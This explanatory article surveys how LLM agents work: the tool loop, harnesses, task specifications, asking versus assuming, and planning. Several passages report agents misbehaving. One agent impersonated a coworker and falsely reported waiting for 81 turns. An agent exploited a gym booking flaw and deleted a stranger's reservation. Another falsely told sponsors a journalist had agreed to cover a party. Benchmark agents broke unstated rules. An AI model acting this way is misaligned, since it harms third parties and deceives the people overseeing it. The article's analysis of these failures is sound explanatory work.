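# How AI agents pursue goals over many steps

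## What an AI agent does that a single-answer system does not

An AI agent is a model placed in a loop. It takes an action toward a goal, receives the result, and uses that result to choose the next action. In most current agents, the model is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text. A single-turn system uses the same kind of model but stops after turning one input into one output. Interest in agents rose steeply in 2025. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted more than twice as many papers on AI agents in that year as in the previous five years combined.

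Suppose an office manager asks an AI system to book a room for a meeting of 40 people on 12 March, for at most £2,000. A single-turn system returns advice. It may suggest hotels and university buildings, list questions to ask about projectors and catering, and draft an enquiry email. It cannot include the venues' current prices unless someone has put them into the input, and the manager still has to contact the venues and book the room. An agent with a web browser, an email account and a payment card can search for venues, read their pages, write to the likely ones, compare the replies and book a room.

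### One pass through the loop

The run starts when the harness, the software around the model, puts the instruction and a description of the available tools into the model's input. The model first outputs a line of text, in an agreed format, that requests a web search for meeting rooms for 40 people. This text has no effect until the harness recognises it as a tool call and sends the query to a search engine. The harness then adds the results, called the observation, to the model's input. The action and its observation together make one step.

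The model now has the instruction, its own first output and the search results. Its second output is a request to open the page of a hotel with a room for 50. The page gives a day rate of £1,700 but no calendar, so the third output is an email asking whether 12 March is free. The hotel replies that another customer has the room that day. The agent tries other venues until one offers a suitable room for £1,850, then books it. The model then writes the manager a message with no tool call, and the harness ends the run. A run can also end without such a message. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommends that the harness enforce stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations.

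Research environments follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model reads the task and the current page and outputs a text command to search or to click on "buy now". The shop then returns the next page, a reward and a signal for whether the episode is over (*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026).

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues use the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The harness, which some researchers call scaffolding, builds each input, interprets each output, calls the tools and keeps track of the state of the work. Since the model only produces output, an agent can act on the world only through the harness. Without an email tool, for example, the same model can draft emails but can't send them. Osmond and Jego argue in *Mind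 the Gap* (2026) that a very capable LLM that only generates text has no agency, whereas a smaller, older model has a great deal if it runs in a loop with permission to write to a database.

The harness also affects how well the agent works. Anthropic's engineers describe a coding agent that made mistakes with file locations after it moved to another folder, because the tool accepted locations relative to the current folder. Without changing the model, they made the tool require the full location every time, and the mistakes stopped. This is one developer's anecdote, without figures, but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, also reports that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can finish. The survey uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting, and treats the harness as separate. It describes measuring how much each contributes to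 the system's ability as an open problem.

### The difference in symbols

A single-turn system makes one choice. Given an input $x$, it draws an output $y$ from a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output:

$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

An agent makes a series of choices. At step $t$ it draws an action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$, which holds the goal $g$, the observations $o$ and the earlier actions:

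$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (g, o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses this form, and many other papers use a similar one. The single-turn system is the special case in which the run has one action. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write that case as a decision process with a horizon of $T = 1$, which ends once the model responds. They contrast single-turn and multi-step processes to separate two ways of training a model, but the contrast also applies to the finished systems.

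The difference lies in what happens after the action. The world is in some state $s_t$, and the action helps to determine the next state, $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, from which the next observation comes. So the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, given the goal and the first observation, is a product with two factors for every step:

$$p(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

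The policy supplies the first factor, and websites, mail servers and venue managers supply the second. In a single-turn system, the input $x$ exists before the model produces any output, whereas an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. If the booking agent writes to three venues, it reads three replies and never learns what a fourth venue would have charged.

The agent does not see the state $s_t$ directly. A hotel's website may show a room as free while someone at the front desk is pencilling another customer into the booking diary, and a quoted price may or may not include tax. The booking diary and the tax rule are part of the state, and the web page is only an observation of it. Researchers therefore model the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.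 Partial observability makes it worthwhile to act just to get information. An email asking about tax does not advance the booking, but it may prevent a bill for £2,200.

The policy also needs the history, because the third venue's page does not show what the first one charged. Zhang and colleagues write the choice as depending only on the current observation, which works only if that observation includes everything the agent has gathered so far. In practice, the harness feeds back to the model as much of the run's record as fits in its context. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement*, for example, gives the agent a bounded window of its history.

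Zhang and colleagues divide outputs into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and actions, which either fetch information or change something. A written comparison of two price quotes is text. Opening a venue's page is an action that fetches information, and paying a deposit is one that changes something, possibly permanently.

| | Single-turn system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None until the answer is complete | An observation after each action |
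| Effect of an error | A wrong answer, which usually does harm only when someone acts on it | A wrong action, which can do harm at once and also shapes later steps |
| What evaluators score | The answer | The final state of the world, and often the trajectory as well |
| What people must supervise | The text, before they use it | The tools, permissions and actions, while the run is under way |

Staufer and colleagues give the standard example of the second row: a chatbot writes malicious code that a person then deploys, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. In the booking task, if a chatbot overstates a room's capacity, the manager can correct the mistake with a phone call. An agent that makes the same mistake may pay a non-refundable deposit before anyone notices. The mistake also stays in the agent's history, and the agent may base later choices on it.

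Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that final outputs are not enough to judge an agent by, and that evaluators should also check whether it kept to its constraints throughout its trajectory. For example, a check of the booking alone would pass an agent that found a good room for £1,900 but sent the full list of attendees, with their home addresses, to a dozen hotels first.

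### Many steps, long inputs and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish between the terms "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which people often apply to agents as though they described one property. A task's horizon is the number of decisions or actions it takes to complete. A model's context length, or context window, is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Memory is a property of the whole system and concerns whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one.

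Any of the three can occur without the others. If the booking takes sixty emails, an agent can carry out this long task with a short context window by having the harness keep only a running summary of them, though the summary may drop the line about tax. A single-turn system that reads a 300-page venue directory and names one hotel handles a long input in one step. A chatbot may remember from one week to the next that the manager likes venues near the station, but still only answer single questions.

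A session is a continuous period of interaction with a user, and a run is one complete attempt at the task. If the hotel takes until the next morning to reply, one run may stretch over two sessions, provided the system has saved its state overnight. When a company advertises "long-term memory", it may therefore be unclear whether the information outlasts the context window, the session or the task.

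### Where the line blurs

Reasoning models are the most common source of confusion. These LLMs produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer, in which they may compare five options, find an arithmetic mistake and correct it. The model receives no outside observation during this process, even though it looks like a series of steps. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the policy first produces a reasoning trace, then an action that depends on the trace, and only the action goes to the environment and brings back an observation. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a method for training agents, counts everything the model generates in one call as a single action. By that count, a thousand lines of reasoning about whether the room is free on 12 March are at most one action, and they cannot settle the question, because the answer has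 to come from the venue. If a product lets the model call a search tool between stretches of reasoning, the model does run in a loop, even though the user sees only one question and one answer.

A system can also make many calls to a model without choosing its own path. Anthropic calls these systems workflows. In a workflow, the developer's code fixes the order of the calls, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. A booking workflow might look up the same ten venues every time, use one model call per venue to extract the price, and send the manager the cheapest option under £2,000. If all ten are full, it reports failure, while an agent could extend the search to the next town. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest system that works. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable, and agents for open-ended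 problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. Agents cost more, and their errors are more likely to accumulate. The advice is based on Anthropic's work with customers, not on a controlled comparison. It still carries some weight, because Anthropic charges for model use and is telling developers they often need less of it.

Even an ordinary chat can contain a loop if the manager takes the place of the harness by pasting each venue's reply into the conversation and asking what to do next.

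*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on how to report security incidents, treats the difference between agents and single-answer systems as one of degree rather than kind, because the features that distinguish agents are much more pronounced in them but not strictly unique to them. Osmond and Jego, however, call it a mistake to treat autonomy as a sliding scale, because moving from a single pass through the model to a loop with tools changes the system's structure. They are right that a system either has the loop or lacks it. But the same loop can run with the manager's approval before every email, before the payment only, or with no approval at all, and those are degrees of autonomy in the ordinary sense. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

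### Competing definitions

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". People used the word in cybernetics, software engineering and philosophy long before they applied it to LLMs, and Staufer and colleagues call current definitions "nebulous". Osmond and Jego compared eleven official and industry frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. The EU's AI Act covers agents under its general term "AI system".

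The most compact definition among developers is the programmer Simon Willison's: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." He adopted it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) after years of avoiding the word "agent". A few weeks later he reported a much looser definition from OpenAI's press material, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". The fixed booking workflow would count as an agent under OpenAI's definition, but not under Willison's if "in a loop" means that the model decides what comes next.

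Staufer and colleagues set thresholds for what counts as an agent so that they could test real products. An agent must be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer and choose its own tools. It must also handle under-specified instructions across a range of related tasks. A chatbot that searches the web five times and then recommends a hotel passes Willison's test but fails this one because it has no write access. Staufer and colleagues add that they use verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation; whether agents have goals in any stronger sense is a separate question.

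Official bodies disagree about how many agents a system needs to count as agentic AI. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a system that acts on its environment with some autonomy, and "agentic AI" mostly for several such agents working together. Osmond and Jego object to a similar distinction in guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, arguing that one model with tools and a goal already raises the relevant risks.

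The definitions differ more sharply on human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight". Qi and colleagues include "explicit human oversight" in their definition of agentic AI. A booking agent that asks the manager before it pays fits the second definition, but it fits the first only if one approval counts as little oversight.

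## Stating the goal, its limits and its test of completion

The instruction "book a room for a meeting of 40 people on 12 March, for at most £2,000" gives a result and a price limit. It leaves open whether the price includes tax, whether the agent may pay a non-refundable deposit, who may see the list of attendees, and what the agent should do if every venue is full. A human assistant with years in the office would know most of this, but an agent has to find out or guess.

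Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, split the specification of a task into four parts:

$$S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$$

$G$ is a test that the final state of the world passes or fails. $I$ is a set of invariants, conditions that must stay true. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent has authority to take, and $B$ is the budget of resources for the run. The manager's sentence supplies only part of $G$. A full specification might look like this:

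| Part | Room booking |
|---|---|
| $G$, outcome test | The venue has confirmed in writing a room that seats 40 on 12 March, for at most £2,000 including tax |
| $I$, invariants | The agent never commits more than £2,000 in total; attendees' personal details stay in the office; other customers' bookings stay as they are |
| $\mathcal{A}$, authorized actions | Search the web, email venues, ask for a provisional hold, pay one refundable deposit |
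| $B$, budget | Two working days and 200 tool calls |

The price limit appears in both $G$ and the invariant because $G$ is checked only at the end of the run. If the limit were only in $G$, an agent could pay deposits on four rooms, keep the cheapest and still pass. The invariant prevents this because it must hold throughout the run.

$G$ also has to name evidence that someone can check. Since the agent can't see the venue's diary, the test "a room is booked" doesn't make clear what counts as proof. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 48 computer tasks, spells out tests that name such evidence. To finish a task about directory permissions, an agent must set the prescribed configuration and run the validation as well as produce the required file.

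### Finishing, finishing within the rules, and stopping

Wang and colleagues distinguish three acceptable endings. A run achieves task completion if the final state $x_T$ passes the test $G$. It achieves policy-compliant completion if, in addition, every action was authorized and the invariants held:

$$G(x_T)\ \text{ and }\ a_t \in \mathcal{A} \text{ for every step } t\ \text{ and every invariant in } I \text{ holds}$$

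An agent terminates safely when it stops without completing the task in a way the specification allows, such as giving up or handing the decision to a person. Suppose the agent gets a room for £1,850 by having the hotel cancel another customer's hold. It has completed the task but broken the rules. If every venue is full and the agent reports this to the manager, it has terminated safely, provided the manager's instruction allowed for that ending. If the instruction didn't, the agent could succeed only by booking something.

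An agent can fail on its goal, its limits and its test of completion in the same run. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. It had no authority to edit the user directory, copied nothing and never stopped to report a problem.

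### Fixing the method or stating the result

A manager can also prescribe the method by naming three hotels and telling the agent to take the cheapest. Like a fixed workflow, this is predictable but fails if all three are full. If the manager states only the result, the agent can book a room by any route, including ones the manager would have forbidden. Because a resourceful route and an unacceptable one end with the same room, only $I$ and $\mathcal{A}$, not $G$, distinguish them.

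Huang and colleagues measured what happens when parts of the specification are missing or ambiguous. They wrote seven versions of each of their 48 tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. Context means the information needed to do the work, such as which of several data sources is authoritative. The constraints correspond roughly to $I$ and $\mathcal{A}$. Five models from 2026, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The evaluators always scored against the complete specification, and a run succeeded only if it both completed the task and complied with the constraints.

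| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish, which a user would notice. Without stated constraints, they finished as often as before but broke the rules in 95% of runs, and someone who checked only the finished work would have seen no difference. The zero in the last row is partly due to the test's design, since the agents could not read the rules that the evaluators applied and the environment contained tools that gave access to protected information. An ordinary office has fewer deliberate temptations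 of this kind. Even so, the agents rarely inferred the limits from the nature of the task.

### Looking up, asking or assuming

An agent that lacks a piece of information can look it up, ask for it or assume an answer. Looking it up makes sense when the answer is somewhere the agent can reach. The venue's terms give the tax, so the agent doesn't need to interrupt the manager. Searching takes extra processing, though. In *AM-Bench*, unclear or missing context raised token use (the amount of text the models processed) by an average of 66,600 tokens per run, from a base of 106,900, and the agents still succeeded less often.

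Only the manager knows whether the meeting could move to 13 March. For such questions, the choice between asking and assuming depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If the guess is wrong with probability $p$, the mistake costs $L$, and a question costs $c$ in delay and attention, asking is worth it when

$$pL > c$$

A wrong guess about biscuits does little harm. But with a non-refundable payment of £1,850, a 5% chance of having the wrong date means an expected loss of more than £90, which far outweighs the effort of sending one email to check.

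*SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of coding agents whose clients give incomplete requirements, instructs the agent to inspect the existing code and attachments first, then ask focused questions about what remains undecided, preferably one topic per message. The instructions add that the current software's behaviour is evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants from the new version. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 underspecified software tasks, found that excess questions can use up the user's effort without improving the result, partly because they bring irrelevant material into the model's input.

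If the agent does assume something, it can at least state the assumption, so that the user can correct what they might otherwise mistake for part of the answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a question and write a long answer, sorts the agents' responses to vague queries into three kinds: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing that the query was vague.

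Agents seldom ask unless the harness encourages it. Across the six incomplete versions in *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, a wider spread than between the models. Nobody answered these questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what answers could have achieved, by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

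$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, $J$ is the success of the actual run, and $F$ is the success rate with complete information. When the goal was missing, estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked. This is probably because an agent can carry on without knowing about a prohibition, but gets stuck without a goal and notices that something is missing.

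### When the details arrive in pieces

The estimate assumes that an agent which receives its answers later does as well as one that had everything at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers cut 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A second LLM played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. One problem first asks how long a boy making snowballs needs to get ready, and later messages say how fast he makes them, how many he wants and how fast they melt. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, collecting more than 200,000 conversations.

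The models scored 39% lower on average than they did with the complete instruction. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models' aptitude (their 90th-percentile score over repeated attempts) fell by 16%, while their unreliability (the gap between their 90th and 10th percentile scores) rose by 112%. The models often answered in full too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after new details had made it wrong. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

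Repeating the instructions helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received complete instructions and 59.1 when it received them in pieces. Repeating all earlier details at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6.

The study tested chat models with a simulated user, not agents acting in an outside environment, so the size of the drop may be different for agents. Laban and colleagues think models would do worse in real conversations, because the simulated user always supplied everything the model needed.

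Newer models still show the effect, though less strongly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team retested the effect, the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when information came in pieces. Losses ranged from about 14 points out of 100 for OpenAI's Luna to 22 for Qwen, and the older GPT-4o lost 19. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that could retrieve documents. Luna, the best of them, lost 5.4 points on F1, a standard measure of answer accuracy.

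Training can reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the gap this way, although the smallest model became worse at single-turn tasks. Until such training is common, a manager who has answered several questions from an agent is better off putting all the answers into one complete instruction and starting a new run.

### Meeting the letter of the goal

A room that holds 40 people standing and costs £1,990 before tax meets the manager's sentence exactly as written. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way its author did not intend. Agents also do this on tests, which inflates their scores.

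The best-known case from ordinary use became public in August 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that a man in Melbourne asked his agent to book a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and used it to book him months further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he then asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent removed the person in first place, described this as a test, and could not undo the removal.

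ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, cites the case as an example of specification gaming. The early booking fits the definition well, since the user got the class he asked for in a way the gym meant to prevent. The removal fits less well, because he had asked whether something was possible and the agent changed the list to find out. The change also didn't move him to first place. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that it did, but the agent's message, as quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* by the security expert Schneier (2026), puts him third.

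The case is plausible, but all of these accounts go back to the user. ABC News in Australia published his story and his exchange with the agent, and ASD's notice relies on ABC. According to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays a BBC report, the events took place in April and the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source harness OpenClaw. It adds that the user has since deleted his blog post about the events without explaining why. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the software company would not discuss specific security matters. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that the user works for a company that sells AI products, and some readers of Schneier's blog doubted the story for similar reasons. Neither the gym nor the person who lost the place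 has publicly confirmed it.

The Guardian's *An AI bot invited me to its party in Manchester* describes a milder case, in which an agent organising a party falsely told dozens of potential sponsors that the journalist writing the article had agreed to cover it. The evidence is better here because the journalist is reporting a false claim about themselves. About 50 people came, so the agent reached its goal. The article does not settle whether the agent made the claim to attract sponsors, which would be specification gaming, or simply by mistake.

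PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* paraphrases the computer scientist Stuart Russell as suggesting that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. This test is too broad, because anyone who states only a result wants the agent to take unlisted actions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the news agency Anadolu that such incidents show an agent pursuing its objective in a way its operator did not intend, and he cautioned against calling every one of them "rogue AI". Thickstun's description fits the four-part specification better because it allows methods the operator never listed but would accept.

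### How far better wording helps

Stating limits explicitly helps a great deal when the user can foresee them. In *AM-Bench*, compliance was 4.7% when the constraints were missing and 98.7% when the specification was complete. But limits can be hard to foresee. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks whether the gym user should have told his agent to book a class without hacking anything or removing anyone from a waiting list, and calls that "awfully specific".

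He could have given a general rule, such as "do nothing that affects other customers". A general rule covers cases nobody thought of, but the agent has to decide what it forbids. Booking the last free place, for example, also affects other customers. When Huang and colleagues left the scope of a constraint open to interpretation, compliance was 46.6%, much higher than with no constraint but much lower than with a precise one.

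Another solution is to use the set $\mathcal{A}$, which lists what the agent may do and excludes everything else. The gym user would not have needed to foresee his agent cancelling a stranger's place, but he would have needed to list every action the booking might legitimately require. If the list is too short, the agent stops at the first unexpected form. Requiring the agent to ask before any step outside the list, or any step it cannot undo, prevents some of these failures but interrupts the user.

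A written specification is also useful after the run has begun. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judge which safeguards could have caught each failure. The model judged that a task contract, meaning a specification fixed at the start, could have caught 64 of them. This figure is an estimate, because nobody repeated the runs with a contract in place. Only four of the 95 failures began with a defective brief. In ten, the agent in charge gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task. A contract would therefore have helped in these runs mainly by providing a fixed text to compare later steps against.

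The manager cannot include facts they do not have when writing the instruction, such as which venues will turn out to be full. An agent may also break a clear rule, because it can lose track of the rule during a long run and because a written rule does not block an action the way a missing permission does. ASD therefore recommends, as well as careful instructions, giving agents only low-risk tasks, avoiding broad access, and reviewing agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

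## Making a plan and deciding when to revise it

A good specification defines success for the booking agent but leaves open what to do first. The agent has to make a plan by breaking the goal into smaller ones and putting them in order. While it works, hotels go on selling rooms to other customers, and some of what it assumed at the start will turn out to be false, so it also has to decide when to keep to its plan and when to make a new one.

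### From a goal to subgoals

The agent can work backwards from the confirmed booking that the manager wants. It can't confirm a room until it has found one that is free and affordable, it can't know which rooms are free until venues reply, and venues won't reply until it writes to them. Reversing this order gives four subgoals: find candidate venues, get quotes, choose a room, and book it.

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built this kind of reasoning into the General Problem Solver, a computer program of the late 1950s. Their method, means-ends analysis, compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between the two and looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new subgoal.

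Hierarchical task networks, which date from the 1970s, start from tasks instead of differences. People write a library of methods in advance, each splitting a task into smaller tasks, and the planner keeps splitting until only executable actions remain. "Book a venue" might have one method for hotels and another for university rooms, which require an internal form. Planning this way is fast and predictable for tasks the library covers, but it doesn't work for tasks the library lacks.

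In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh brought a similar idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a policy through rewards. In their options framework, an option is a triple $(\mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta)$, where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy it follows, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends in state $s$. For example, the option "Get a quote from this hotel" can start once the agent has the hotel's address. It covers the first email and any reminders, and it ends when a price arrives or the third reminder goes unanswered. It may take many steps, but a planner can treat it as a single choice.

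An LLM can propose subgoals for almost any task without a hand-written library. Nothing guarantees that they are complete, or that they suit the website in front of the agent. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested such plans on 104 tasks on live websites, using three small models from 2025. In their system, the model first writes a plan $P = [g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n]$ of subgoals, then carries out each subgoal through clicks, typing and other actions. After each attempt, a second model call checks whether the new state $s'$ meets the subgoal's conditions:

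$$\Phi(g_i, s') = 1 \text{ if the effects of } g_i \text{ hold in } s', \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The check tests separately whether each subgoal is complete. It can make mistakes. The researchers agreed with only 41 of the 50 verdicts they reviewed by hand.

GPT-5-nano, the best of the three models, divided tasks into too many subgoals. Its plans in ordinary English averaged 5.5 subgoals per task, compared with 3.0 in human plans, and 29% of its subgoals matched nothing in the human plan. The agent needed 11.9 actions per task to carry out those plans and 7.1 to carry out the human ones. Some detail helps, since splitting a subgoal that the agent could not carry out often made it achievable. But detail does harm when it is based on something the model has not seen. Aghzal and colleagues warn against this in their prompt, using the task of finding the cheapest red T-shirt as an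 example. A bad plan selects a particular Nike shirt that the model has made up, while a good plan searches for red T-shirts, filters by low price and takes the top result, so the agent chooses a shirt after it can see what the shop sells.

The model's plans improved when it wrote them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that gives each action preconditions and effects. In the booking task, the precondition for paying a deposit would be that the venue has confirmed the date, and the effect would be that the room is reserved. This makes it easy to see the fault in a plan that pays before the venue confirms. The PDDL plans averaged 4.4 subgoals and 8.9 actions, and agents carried them out almost as well as the human plans. Even with human plans, the agent completed only 36.4% of tasks, mostly because it could not turn sound subgoals into the right clicks.

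### Planning the whole run, or one step at a time

The simplest design produces the whole plan before the first action. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write it as a single draw from the policy given only the goal:

$$(a_1, \dots, a_T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)$$

The agent can't know yet which hotels the search will return, so later steps have to refer to the results of earlier ones. In the tests by Otani and colleagues, the model does this with numbered placeholders. A booking plan of this kind might read:

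1. Search for venues near the office that seat 40.
2. Email every venue from step 1 to ask whether 12 March is free and what the total price is, including tax.
3. From the replies to step 2, pick the cheapest free room at £2,000 or less.
4. Ask the venue from step 3 to hold the room.
5. Pay the refundable deposit and get written confirmation.

The harness then works through the list and calls the model again only to read the replies. Suppose the hotel from step 3 sold its room an hour before the agent asked for a hold. An agent that can't replan has failed, even though the next-cheapest room is available for £1,850. If the harness allows replanning, it sends the model the goal and the record so far, and the model writes new remaining steps, starting with a hold on that room.

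The second design is the basic loop, in which the agent plans only its next action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The standard version, ReAct (Yao et al., 2022), prompts the model to write a short piece of reasoning before each action. In the booking task, the agent searches, sees that two of the ten venues have closed for repairs, and writes to the other eight. It can respond to each surprise as it comes without having to revise a plan.

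But it can also lose sight of the whole task. The agent may spend the afternoon haggling with the first hotel that answers, because no plan reminds it to collect other quotes. Planning step by step also uses more input. Every call to the model includes the instruction and the tool descriptions again, plus a history that grows with each step. If the fixed part takes $F$ tokens and each step adds $m$, then $n$ steps take

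$$nF + \frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. With $F = 3{,}000$, $m = 500$ and ten steps, that comes to 52,500. A full plan takes one call of 3,000 tokens. If it fails after five steps and the model has to replan, the second call takes 5,500, for a total of 8,500. These figures are only an illustration, and they assume that the tools can do all the work between calls, including reading the hotels' replies.

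### Searching and simulating

A third design compares several courses of action before choosing one. The agent could consider what might follow from writing to hotels, asking the university or using a booking agency. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. Three alternatives at each of five steps give $3^5 = 243$ sequences. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the search manageable by mainly exploring the branches that have scored best so far. The Go program AlphaGo combined it with neural networks. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, has a language model propose and score alternative lines of reasoning in a similar branching structure.

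Search works best when the agent can try out a move and take it back. A Go program can do so on its internal board, but the booking agent can't unsend an email. It has to estimate what would happen, which leads to the fourth design, simulation with a world model. A world model predicts the next observation from the history and a proposed action:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim \hat{p}(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$$

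A world model estimates how likely each observation is after an action, so an agent can simulate a run without acting in the real environment. The agent feeds each predicted observation back into the model, simulates several runs to their end, and carries out the first part of the best one. Dreamer, a system from 2020, learned a world model of its environment and used simulated runs to improve its policy. For text tasks, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the language model itself as the world model.

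Prediction errors accumulate in such a simulation. If each predicted step has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five steps of a five-step prediction are right only 59% of the time. Simulation also suits some questions better than others. A language model can predict that a hotel will answer an enquiry with a price, but it can't find out by simulation whether the room is free.

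These designs address different problems and can be combined. Search and simulation help an agent find a good plan, but the agent must still decide how much of it to carry out before planning again. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Learning When to Plan*. They describe Tree of Thoughts as improving the search at one decision point, while their own work concerns when to plan during a run. One way to decide when to replan is model predictive control, an engineering method that plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first and plans again from the new observation.

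### Why commit to a plan at all

Making a new plan before every action would let an agent use everything it had learned so far, but planning takes time and resources, and the world changes in the meantime. An agent that keeps weighing all its options may find that the best one has gone by the time it has finished. Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) that all real agents are limited in this way.

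On their account, a plan saves reasoning in two ways. First, it narrows the remaining questions. Once the booking agent has settled on the hotel by the station, it only has to work out how to secure that room. Second, it rules out conflicting options, so the agent can ignore an advertisement for a conference centre without working out whether the centre would have been better. Commitment also helps other people. For example, the manager can send out invitations with the hotel's address on them.

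An agent that ignored everything outside its plan would keep sending forms to a hotel that had closed. Bratman, Israel and Pollack therefore added an override, which lets the agent reconsider a decision when something important enough happens. The override's sensitivity is hard to set. A cautious agent has a sensitive override and wastes effort reconsidering plans that were fine. A bold agent rarely reconsiders, so it gets more done while its plan works, but it misses better offers and is slow to notice when the plan stops working.

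### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, where holes appear and later vanish. An agent that reaches a hole before it vanishes scores that hole's points. The agents could see the whole grid, but planning a route took time, and holes appeared and vanished while they planned.

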